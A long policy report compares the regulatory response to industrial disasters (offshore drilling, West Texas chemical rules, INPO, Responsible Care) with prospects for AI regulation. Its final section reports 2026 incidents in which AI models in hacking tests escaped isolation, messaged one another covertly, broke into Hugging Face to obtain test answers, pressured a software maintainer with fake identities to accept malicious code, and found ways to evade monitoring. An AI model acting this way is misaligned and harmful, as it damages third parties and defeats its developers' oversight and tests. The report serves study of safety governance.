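By May 2016 the center's members were 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment companies, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. About 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than a thousand other contractors worked in the Gulf of Mexico. The National Academies thought that fees and compulsory audits might be deterring companies from joining, and that the center's link to the API raised doubts about its objectivity. In *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), they recommended making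 the center independent and requiring every offshore company to belong. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, the center's director replied that it already had several of the recommended programmes in place and that "we'd love for everybody to be a member".

The API kept the center and made it cheaper to join. Around 2021 it stopped charging its own members extra and cut the fee for others to $5,000 a year, according to World Oil (2022). By comparison, INPO's budget for its first full year was about $200,000 per company that had paid its share.

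More of the industry did join, and by 2023 the members accounted for about two-thirds of offshore production. But the National Academies found "little evidence" that companies were working together on their safety culture, according to the press release by Blatt (2023), *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico Offshore Oil*. Fear of being sued over shared near-miss reports had also slowed data sharing. Oil companies lack the legal protection that airlines have for such reports.

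According to Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, the center's members did 78 per cent of the offshore work in 2024, but its reports for 2020–24 included only 3 of the 12 deaths that the government classed as occupational. Many of the other nine happened at companies that had not joined. The blog also found that only two drilling contractors were members, and that Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not one of them.

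### Chemical rules after the West explosion

On 17 April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded in a burning fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and wrecking much of the surrounding neighbourhood. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August. The EPA published its response, an expansion of the accident prevention programme it had run since 1996, on 13 January 2017, 45 months after the explosion and one week before Obama left office.

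The rule would have required some plants to hire outside auditors after an accident, investigate the root causes of serious incidents and consider safer technology. It did not add ammonium nitrate to the programme's list of chemicals, so these requirements would not have applied to a warehouse like the one in West. Federal investigators had concluded in 2016 that somebody started the fire deliberately, which gave opponents grounds to argue that the rule addressed the wrong problem.

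| Date | What the EPA did |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Issued the stronger rule |
| June 2017 | Delayed it by 20 months |
| November 2019 | Rescinded the audits, root-cause analyses and technology reviews |
| February 2024 | Restored many of the 2017 requirements |
| March 2025 | Announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule |
| February 2026 | Proposed to weaken it |

A federal court struck down the delay in 2018, so some duties to coordinate with local emergency services took effect. EPA's *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule* shows that the 2019 version removed all the major prevention measures before plants had to follow them. The 2024 rule gave plants until 2027 to adopt most of the restored measures, and until 2028 to include them in the plans they file. States and industry groups challenged the rule in court before those deadlines, according to *RMP Rulemaking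 Redux*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

More than 13 years after West, the main federal requirements have still not come into force. Minovi (2026), who campaigns for stronger rules, called the process a "never-ending game of ping pong" in *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*.

EPA's 2026 proposal would no longer require existing plants to review safer technology, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's entry for the proposal lists expected savings of about $235–242 million a year. Minovi puts the number of plants in the programme at roughly 12,000, so the average saving is about $20,000 per plant a year.

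EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) says the agency wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rule reduces accidental releases. That is a fair test for a rule that has been in force for years, but EPA has never required these audits and reviews across the whole industry, so it could hardly have collected national data on whether they work.

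The older programme has lasted through all this. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments require the EPA to have prevention rules, so an administration can trim them but cannot abolish them on its own. Congress also kept funding the Chemical Safety Board, even though President Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed closing it.

### How long it takes to reverse a rule

The first Trump administration finished its well control revision 27 months after inauguration and signed its chemical rule at 34 months. The Biden administration replaced them 31 and 37 months after its own inauguration.

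Agencies have to publish a proposal, take comments and explain the change well enough to survive a lawsuit, which takes more than half of a four-year term. That leaves each version 11 to 21 months before the next president can start the process again. At the same pace, the 2026 proposals would become final between April 2027 and February 2028.

A compliance date more than about two years after a rule is issued will often fall in the next administration, and a longer phase-in makes this more likely. The 2017 chemical rule gave plants until 2021 to adopt its main prevention measures. Regulators face a difficult choice because plants need time to make expensive changes.

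### Did Responsible Care and the safety case work?

Responsible Care, the chemical makers' voluntary programme, can be studied by comparing its members with a large group of similar companies that never joined. INPO has no such group. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members among American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's reported toxic releases from the public inventory that Congress created after Bhopal and weighted them by how poisonous the chemicals were. They then scored each company by how far its plants were above or below the estimated normal level for plants of the same size and line of business.

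Members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme started out dirtier than other companies and, if anything, improved more slowly after it began. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary scheme without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the work. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four industries' programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* and found support for this. The chemical programme attracted heavier polluters, while a forestry programme that was willing to expel members did not.

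In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. But in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent between 1988 and 1993.

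Both results could be right. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours, so a company might follow the safety code and neglect the pollution one. The estimates also depend heavily on how well the statistics account for companies choosing whether to join. I put more weight on the pollution finding because two teams reached similar answers with different methods, and because accidents are rare enough to make the accident estimate fragile. The accident finding is still more relevant to preventing disasters, and it's a reason not to write off voluntary programmes.

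The evidence on British safety cases is disputed. Every offshore installation had to have one, so there are no British platforms without them to use as a comparison. The best early figures, the fall in expected deaths that the Health and Safety Executive reported in 1995, came from the operators' own risk calculations. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but it had only that one in the 21 years after North Sea gas production began in 1967. Even if the yearly risk had stayed constant from 1967 to 2026, there would be a more than one in three chance that a single disaster would fall in those first 21 years.

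American officials have not been persuaded by safety cases either. In 2014 the Chemical Safety Board's staff wanted California to adopt them for its oil refineries, but two of the three board members voted to put off the decision. The National Academies noted that the Interior Department had long used a similar process, with good results, to approve plans for deepwater projects. Copying the North Sea system fully would take many more technical staff, and inspections would have to last several days instead of the day or less that is usual in America.

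### Why some reforms unravel

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after they passed. He argued that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it, as when companies invest because they expect it to stay, or when old interest groups break up and new ones form that want to keep it. Airline deregulation lasted partly because it closed the old regulator and airlines rebuilt their networks for open competition. The 1986 tax reform, which removed many special tax breaks, eroded because the groups that wanted such breaks were still there and had lost little by waiting.

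| Reform | State in late 2026 | Legal basis | What a company risks by ignoring it | Evidence that it cut accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (1979) | Stronger than at its founding | Private agreement | Dearer insurance, pressure on its board | Good record, but shared with the NRC |
| Well control rule (2016) | Revised twice, third revision proposed | Interior Department rule | Government penalties | Inconclusive |
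| Center for Offshore Safety (2011) | Exists, with no power to compel | Part of a trade association | Nothing | None measured |
| Chemical prevention programme (1996) | In force | EPA rule that a statute requires | Government penalties | Not examined here |
| Additions after West (2017) | Main parts never in force | EPA rule | Nothing yet | None possible yet |

The chemical additions fit Patashnik's argument best. Plants had not yet paid for the audits and reviews when the EPA rescinded them, so no company stood to lose money from repeal and the industry had a strong reason to keep lobbying. The well control rule fits fairly well, since operators had bought equipment to meet it and later disputes have mostly been about testing, monitoring and paperwork. But much of the rule came from standards the industry had written itself, which could also explain why nobody tried very hard to remove those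 parts.

INPO's members have built their training, insurance and careers around it. Only the start-ups, which have invested nothing in it, are hesitating. The Center for Offshore Safety has survived too, but it requires so little that nobody has needed to get rid of it, so its survival is poor evidence of success.

The double-hull requirement for tankers was safe from repeal once shipowners had bought the new ships, as Patashnik's argument would also predict. Before most owners had complied, a new administration could not change the timetable by itself, because Congress had put all of it in the statute.

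A statute seems to matter mainly for government reforms that companies have not yet adapted to, and INPO never needed one. Industry pays for both INPO and the Center for Offshore Safety, but only INPO can put serious pressure on a company, so independent funding explains less than one might expect. Congress increased the safety bureau's budget but never acted on the commission's proposal to fund offshore regulators from industry fees, so we can't tell from the American offshore industry whether such funding would have helped.

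Penalties are the feature most clearly associated with improvements in safety. INPO's members faced them, while Responsible Care's members did not in that programme's first decade. Reforms are also more likely to last when companies gain from them. A utility that saves $10 million by avoiding a shutdown has a reason to stay in INPO even after memories of Three Mile Island fade. These patterns come from four reforms, chosen partly because their histories are well documented, so they should be checked against other cases. Patashnik's theory is also flexible enough that four cases would be unlikely to contradict it.

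## Does the record of industrial disasters apply to AI?

The dated cases are a fair guide to what would follow a sudden AI accident in one country that people could soon trace to one company's system. All 13 American responses in the earlier table produced a law within 27 months, although the table leaves out most of the accidents that changed nothing. The cases are a poorer guide to what would follow an accident with a disputed cause, or to the chance of a treaty. A quick law may also miss the danger that the accident revealed, and much of the argument over AI warning shots is about this possibility.

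### What people expect from an AI accident

Those who expect strict limits usually cite Three Mile Island. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post, disputes the claim that an AI disaster would change as little as COVID-19 did. It argues that the public had nobody obvious to blame for a virus, but could blame a technology company for an AI accident. Three Mile Island may not have killed anyone, yet activists won rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build. The post predicts something like the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included a new department, much bigger intelligence budgets and a war against a country that wasn't responsible for the attacks.

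That account overstates the accident's effect, since Walker found it was only one of several reasons for the cancelled reactors. In the cases with dates, having a firm to blame was only weakly associated with faster laws. One reader of the post expected strong rules after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones were more likely.

Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that people learn from an event only if they are already prepared to interpret it. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In Elmore's view, a warning shot works when people quickly recognise it as evidence they already knew would confirm the danger, and when it points to something they should do next. Elmore imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates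 that this would reduce suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation.

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 fits Elmore's argument well, because only a few engineers could understand the warning. Elixir Sulfanilamide fits it less well, because parents could understand that a medicine had poisoned their children without knowing anything about drug regulation.

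*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI far more capable than humans would not make a clumsy mistake that people could recover from. Any disaster we survive will therefore probably come from a weaker system, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people and that the companies must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

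Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a small catastrophe might still lead to a ban if politicians were already looking for a reason to impose one. They cite the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent, because officials already wanted to invade and used attacks that Iraq had not carried out as the justification.

*Preparing for a warning shot* questions the older theory that AI would go from harmless to unstoppable too quickly to give any warning. AI systems have turned out to be good at some dangerous things and bad at others, and progress may be slower than that theory assumed. Survivable failures therefore look more likely than they once did, but the post says almost nobody is working on how to respond to one.

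The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Warning shots a theory* (2026) that no warning shot is needed and that industrial disasters are the wrong comparison for AI. He reasons that politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because it was never going to kill them, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone. He thinks that once politicians understand this, they should treat AI as they would a possible war. He prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

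But governments that recognised the danger of nuclear weapons early went on to build them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several cover the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, which achieved little, and the American plan of 1946 for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. AI itself provides better evidence for Krueger's view. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Britain founded an AI Safety Institute eleven months later without any disaster. That would count as a short time to first institution, though the institute could not order companies to do anything.

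Other people expect reform to come fast but be poorly targeted. Readers of the post on curtailing AI research worried that Congress would write rules by its own criteria, accidentally outlaw promising safety work, and leave researchers thinking that whatever was legal was safe. One pointed out that rules for nuclear power left nuclear weapons almost untouched, and imagined the public being banned from buying powerful chips while the AI laboratories continued their work.

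The industrial record supports this worry better than it supports the other four views. The steamboat law of 1838 gave inspectors no standard for a safe boiler. The right-to-know law after Bhopal mostly covered routine pollution, and the chemical rule after the explosion in West, Texas, would not have applied to the warehouse that exploded. One exception is the American drug law of 1938, which required the safety tests that the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide had skipped.

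Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The response times in this report run to the first binding law, whatever it requires. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so they would see an incident-reporting law as a failure even if it passed in ten weeks, which is very fast by this report's measure.

### Would people know that AI was the cause?

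*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The event has to be likely, early enough to matter, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further AI development, and a good policy must be available. The post applies every criterion except the policy one to a pandemic made with AI's help, three military or police uses of AI, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and none of these scenarios passes easily.

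A pandemic would certainly be visceral, but it would be hard to tie to AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The AI developer's records might help, but companies may keep only the conversations their software has flagged as dangerous, and software that failed to stop a request could easily fail to flag it too. A careful attacker could also split the work between several accounts or run a model on their own computers.

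AI is easier to detect in a cyberattack, because an AI agent works at a speed no human hacker could match. But AI will soon play some part in nearly every attack, so its presence may no longer shock anyone. An attack could also increase demand for AI, since defenders want the same tools as attackers. The post describes a similar problem with armed robots. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with cutting its casualties by up to 30 per cent, and voters elsewhere may decide that their own soldiers should have them.

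Most of the industrial accidents did not have this problem, because it was easy to identify the platform that burned or the ship that hit the reef. Thalidomide is a better match for an AI harm that builds up slowly. A company sold the drug for four years before doctors linked it to birth defects, and our clocks leave out those years. Bhopal shows that people can still dispute the cause even when everyone knows which plant leaked.

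Among sudden accidents, the 737 MAX crashes may be the closest match to AI, because flight-control software contributed to both. Investigators could work out what the software had done. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast air-crash investigation with the usual response to a misbehaving AI, in which the company retrains the system until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it.

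Not knowing why an AI system failed would probably affect the quality of a law more than its speed. Politicians need to know whom to hold responsible, and they can act before they know the cause, as the Interior Secretary did after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. But the officials who wrote the drilling rules that autumn needed to know about the cement and the pressure test. After an AI accident, governments might identify the company within days and still not know which technical failure a rule should address.

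### The five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 to learn when a warning shot leads to a treaty. It identified five conditions that seem to help if they are in place beforehand. The table compares three of the cases and a future AI accident on these conditions.

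| Condition | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 | AI accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body that can convene states and draft a treaty | IAEA | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization | None with both technical expertise and diplomatic standing |
| Clear cause | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | Depends on the event |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely for networks or disease |
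| Governments' interests aligned | Yes, once Gorbachev proposed a treaty | Yes, by 1987 | No | Weakly, between the US and China |
| A solution ready | Guidelines from 1984–85 | Substitute chemicals, draft limits | In part | Proposals, mostly untried |
| Result | Two treaties in 5 months | Montreal Protocol, 28 months after the discovery | Revised health regulations in 53 months, a new agreement in 65 | – |

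Three Mile Island met fewer of these conditions. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident harmed nobody abroad and exposed no gap in international law.

The ozone hole was a warning shot without an accident, since scientists found it by measurement. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and the industry lobbied successfully against regulation for the next ten years. By the time researchers published the discovery of the hole in 1985, governments were already negotiating through the UN Environment Programme. *The Option Space* credits the resulting agreement partly to DuPont, a leading producer, which had developed substitutes and stopped opposing limits, and partly to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz. Governments started with modest limits that they could tighten later. They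 have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

COVID-19 did far more harm but led to a weaker agreement. The World Health Organization and treaty rules on reporting outbreaks already existed, and governments had strengthened those rules after the SARS epidemic of 2003. But the United States and China blamed each other for the pandemic, and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens. The pandemic agreement of 2025 has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join it.

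I would not put much weight on the list as a set of requirements. Four cases are too few to test five conditions, and The Option Space calls its findings a rough map. The ozone case also fits the condition of a clear cause poorly, because the measurements that firmly tied the Antarctic hole to CFCs came out just after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The cost of the remedy may matter as much as anything on the list, as the contrast between the treaties after Chernobyl and the failed amendment after Fukushima suggests. Substitutes made the Montreal limits affordable. A promise to report AI accidents to other governments would also be cheap, but a limit on how powerful an AI system may become would be extremely expensive for whoever was ahead.

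People keep proposing an IAEA for AI because no such body exists. Some object that governments disagree about the danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the main powers already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each system can supply further evidence. It answers the objection that software is too intangible to inspect by noting that developing the most advanced systems takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy. Hatz's review includes the counterargument that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that controls on hardware can't undo the release of a trained model.

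Rivalry with China is the part of the AI problem with the least precedent in industrial disasters. AI companies can argue that almost any limit would hand the future to a hostile power, an argument Union Carbide could not make against safer storage tanks. Countries agreed to the Chernobyl treaties during the Cold War, so rivalry does not rule out agreements that require little of the countries signing them. It is a much bigger obstacle to inspection. One of the works that Hatz covers, a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked revealing secrets. According to another, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan because it would have locked in the American lead.

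### Proposals, and who wrote them

In the cases with known dates, laws came sooner where a proposal already existed, and proposals for AI now exist. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly agreed that outsiders should test the most advanced systems before release, and that a standards body should certify the systems and be able to restrict access to any it judged too dangerous. None of the three wanted a broad crackdown on AI.

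The rough agreement on AI has not yet become a bill. The AI executives want one American system instead of differing state rules. That reopens the dispute over whether federal law should override state law, which held up the oil-spill bill for years. Even with that bill ready, Congress took 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill to settle the dispute.

Governments short of time also tend to adopt whatever rules are ready and look easy, and in AI those would probably be the industry's. The 2010 offshore safety management rule was adopted in much this way. Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies are behaving like DuPont in 1987, which had a commercial reason to want strict limits, or like the oil industry, which had a reason to want mild ones. Either way, their support would probably speed up a law.

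The government might also protect the industry after a disaster. Cristian Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical to national security and the economy. A government with that view might respond with loans and contracts. Trout adds that the more someone expects a harsh regulatory backlash, the less they should expect a bailout, and vice versa.

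### Could AI companies copy INPO?

INPO is the model that people most often recommend to AI companies. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. It argues that industry consortia were key to safety in both, and that similar bodies could use AI companies' expertise without burdening them too much. It makes two recommendations to national regulators and five to AI consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers formed in 2023.

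Successful precedents are scarce. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six comparable efforts that seemed relevant to AI and had enough information to study. One reason is that governments rather than companies developed many of the most powerful technologies.

INPO also depended on several supports outside itself, and AI has only some of them.

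| Support | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One meltdown turned opinion against every plant | Probably as strong |
| A regulator that can stop everyone | The NRC froze licensing in 1979 | No federal licence to freeze |
| A mutual insurer | NEIL, from 1980 | None for catastrophes |
| Shared liability by law | Up to $5 million a reactor in 1979 | None |
| Full membership | Every American nuclear utility | Most leading American developers |
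| Agreed good practice | The best that inspectors found at any plant | Still changing quickly |
| Limited competition | Most utilities had their own territory | Companies race for the same customers |

Companies that share a reputation have reason to care about one another's conduct, and Trout gives an example of how strong this pressure was in nuclear power. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and they did. AI companies would have similar reasons to worry about one another. But a company that cuts corners gets the whole benefit and shares the damage from a disaster with its rivals. Trout adds that even well-meaning companies are dangerous if there are enough of them, since only one has to misjudge a system and release it.

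Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the forum, but membership was voluntary, the forum had no legal authority, and no government agency supervised it. The article proposes copying the American securities industry, in which firms write binding rules for themselves and a federal agency has to approve them. *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, rejects voluntary bodies altogether as a substitute for government.

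Specialist insurers now cover small and medium failures of AI products, but not catastrophes. Trout would start by having the government require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that they own together. The mutual would inspect its members, and government approval would protect them from antitrust claims over safety work. A mutual seems better suited to this than an ordinary insurer, since American nuclear plants had commercial liability cover before Three Mile Island and it did not prevent the accident. Trout works for a company that insures AI and might gain from such a requirement, though it did not fund the research.

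The nuclear history supports part of this plan, since tying insurance to INPO helped keep utilities compliant, although the tie came after INPO's founding. For AI, the insurance tie might have to come first, because no regulator has frozen licences to frighten companies into cooperating. Without pressure from either insurers or regulators, an AI version of INPO would probably end up more like the chemical makers' Responsible Care.

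An American club would also leave out foreign developers and anyone adapting a published model. Its members could be harmed by accidents at companies they had no right to inspect. Nuclear operators dealt with this problem by founding a world association 37 months after Chernobyl.

### Does AI change faster than institutions form?

In the dated cases, the median time from disaster to law was 17 months, and the median time until the law took force was 33 months. AI can change a great deal in either period. Less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, hackers used an AI agent that carried out most of an espionage campaign on its own. A rule written to describe the systems of 2022 would not have covered that agent.

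AI may change too much for a slow rule to still address the right hazard, and none of the industrial cases had quite this problem. Single-hulled tankers had changed little by the time the American phase-out applied to them, so the rule still addressed the right hazard. The reactors at Three Mile Island and elsewhere ran for decades on one design. Offshore drilling comes closer, since companies had moved into much deeper water before the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the rules had not kept up.

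Rules that set a goal and require companies to prove they have met it should stay useful longer than rules that target a specific fault. Hatz's review includes a proposal of this kind for AI, under which developers would have to show that each system keeps specified risks below a threshold. The proposal closely resembles the British safety case. But safety cases need a regulator with enough skilled staff to judge them. Although Britain already had an experienced safety regulator on land, it took 52 months after Piper Alpha to write the regulations, longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to December 2026.

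## How has the response to the AI incidents of 2026 compared so far?

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into the systems of real companies during tests. By 6 December, four and a half months after the first disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside assessors in and held back some models. The US government had set up a task force and collected voluntary promises, but Congress had not passed a law.

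The response to the AI incidents of 2026 has not been slow so far compared with the industrial cases. Only three of the 23 dated responses produced a law within four and a half months, and only one of the 12 dated institutions existed by then. Firms never had to comply with the main requirement that early.

| Measure | AI incidents, to 6 December 2026 | Median of the industrial cases |
|---|---|---|
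| Time to first institution | None yet, or 2 months if the US task force counts | 17.5 months |
| Time to law | None yet | 17 months |
| Time to force | None yet | 33 months |

The first entry depends on whether the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, counts as a new institution. It has set deadlines for companies, so it does more than the temporary inquiries excluded from the industrial figures. But it is a committee of existing officials with 120 days to settle a policy, so strictly speaking, no new institution exists yet.

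### What the models did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using isolated computers and leaving out many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the open internet anyway, and found a way to leave messages for one another although each was meant to work alone. Most of the activity came from a research model the company never planned to release.

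From 10 July the models targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The break-in did not improve the models' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read that the test also checked how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not. They rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages. Some models refused to take part.

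Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its models were responsible and announced it the next day. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the news that afternoon. This report measures the response from 21 July, when the public learned whose models were responsible. Starting from the break-in would add less than two weeks. But in late May an OpenAI team had noticed models leaving messages and reaching the internet, and the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was going on. The measurement leaves out those eight weeks, just as the one for thalidomide leaves out the years when the drug was on sale.

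After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake at Irregular, a firm that runs such tests, had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, and in September it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Irregular's tests had also put OpenAI models online by mistake. In one of them, the invented name of a target matched a real internet domain.

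Meta and Google then confirmed similar cases. A Meta model had hacked one company, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini had hacked three, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

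AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no model escaped. Its staff detected the activity on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour, and found no resulting real-world harm. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Nobody reported an injury in any of these incidents. They resemble the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, except that the public heard about them within days or weeks. They were sudden, and the public and policymakers learned of them at the same time, as a focusing event requires. But the direct victims were mostly companies with compromised computers, so the incidents produced no scenes like an oiled beach or an evacuated neighbourhood.

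### Held-back models and outside assessors

OpenAI acted first. By 26 August it had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more training and testing. Staff should now stop any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI attributed the tighter safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model.

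In September OpenAI dropped the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so the company went only weeks without a new release.

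Anthropic's training delay has a weaker link to the incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

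OpenAI and Anthropic also let outsiders investigate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published their own study of the Hugging Face incident the same day OpenAI published its account. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to examine its cases, with access to staff and records.

Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. Six METR staff now have access similar to that of Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

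Anthropic compared its METR staff to resident bank examiners. They also resemble the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posted at every nuclear plant after Three Mile Island, but those inspectors were backed by a regulator's powers. The AI assessors work by invitation and cannot order a company to do anything. They can publish what they find, however, while INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, keeps its evaluations from the public. An early test suggests the access is useful. In three weeks at OpenAI, two researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid the company's monitoring, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

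### What governments did

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House was still considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

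Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first action came within ten days, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. This led the task force to tell AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious, but the task force first instructed the industry after an incident that involved the government itself.

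The charter the task force adopted on 15 October gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force will commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of its vice chairs will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

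On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the accord's promises. By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

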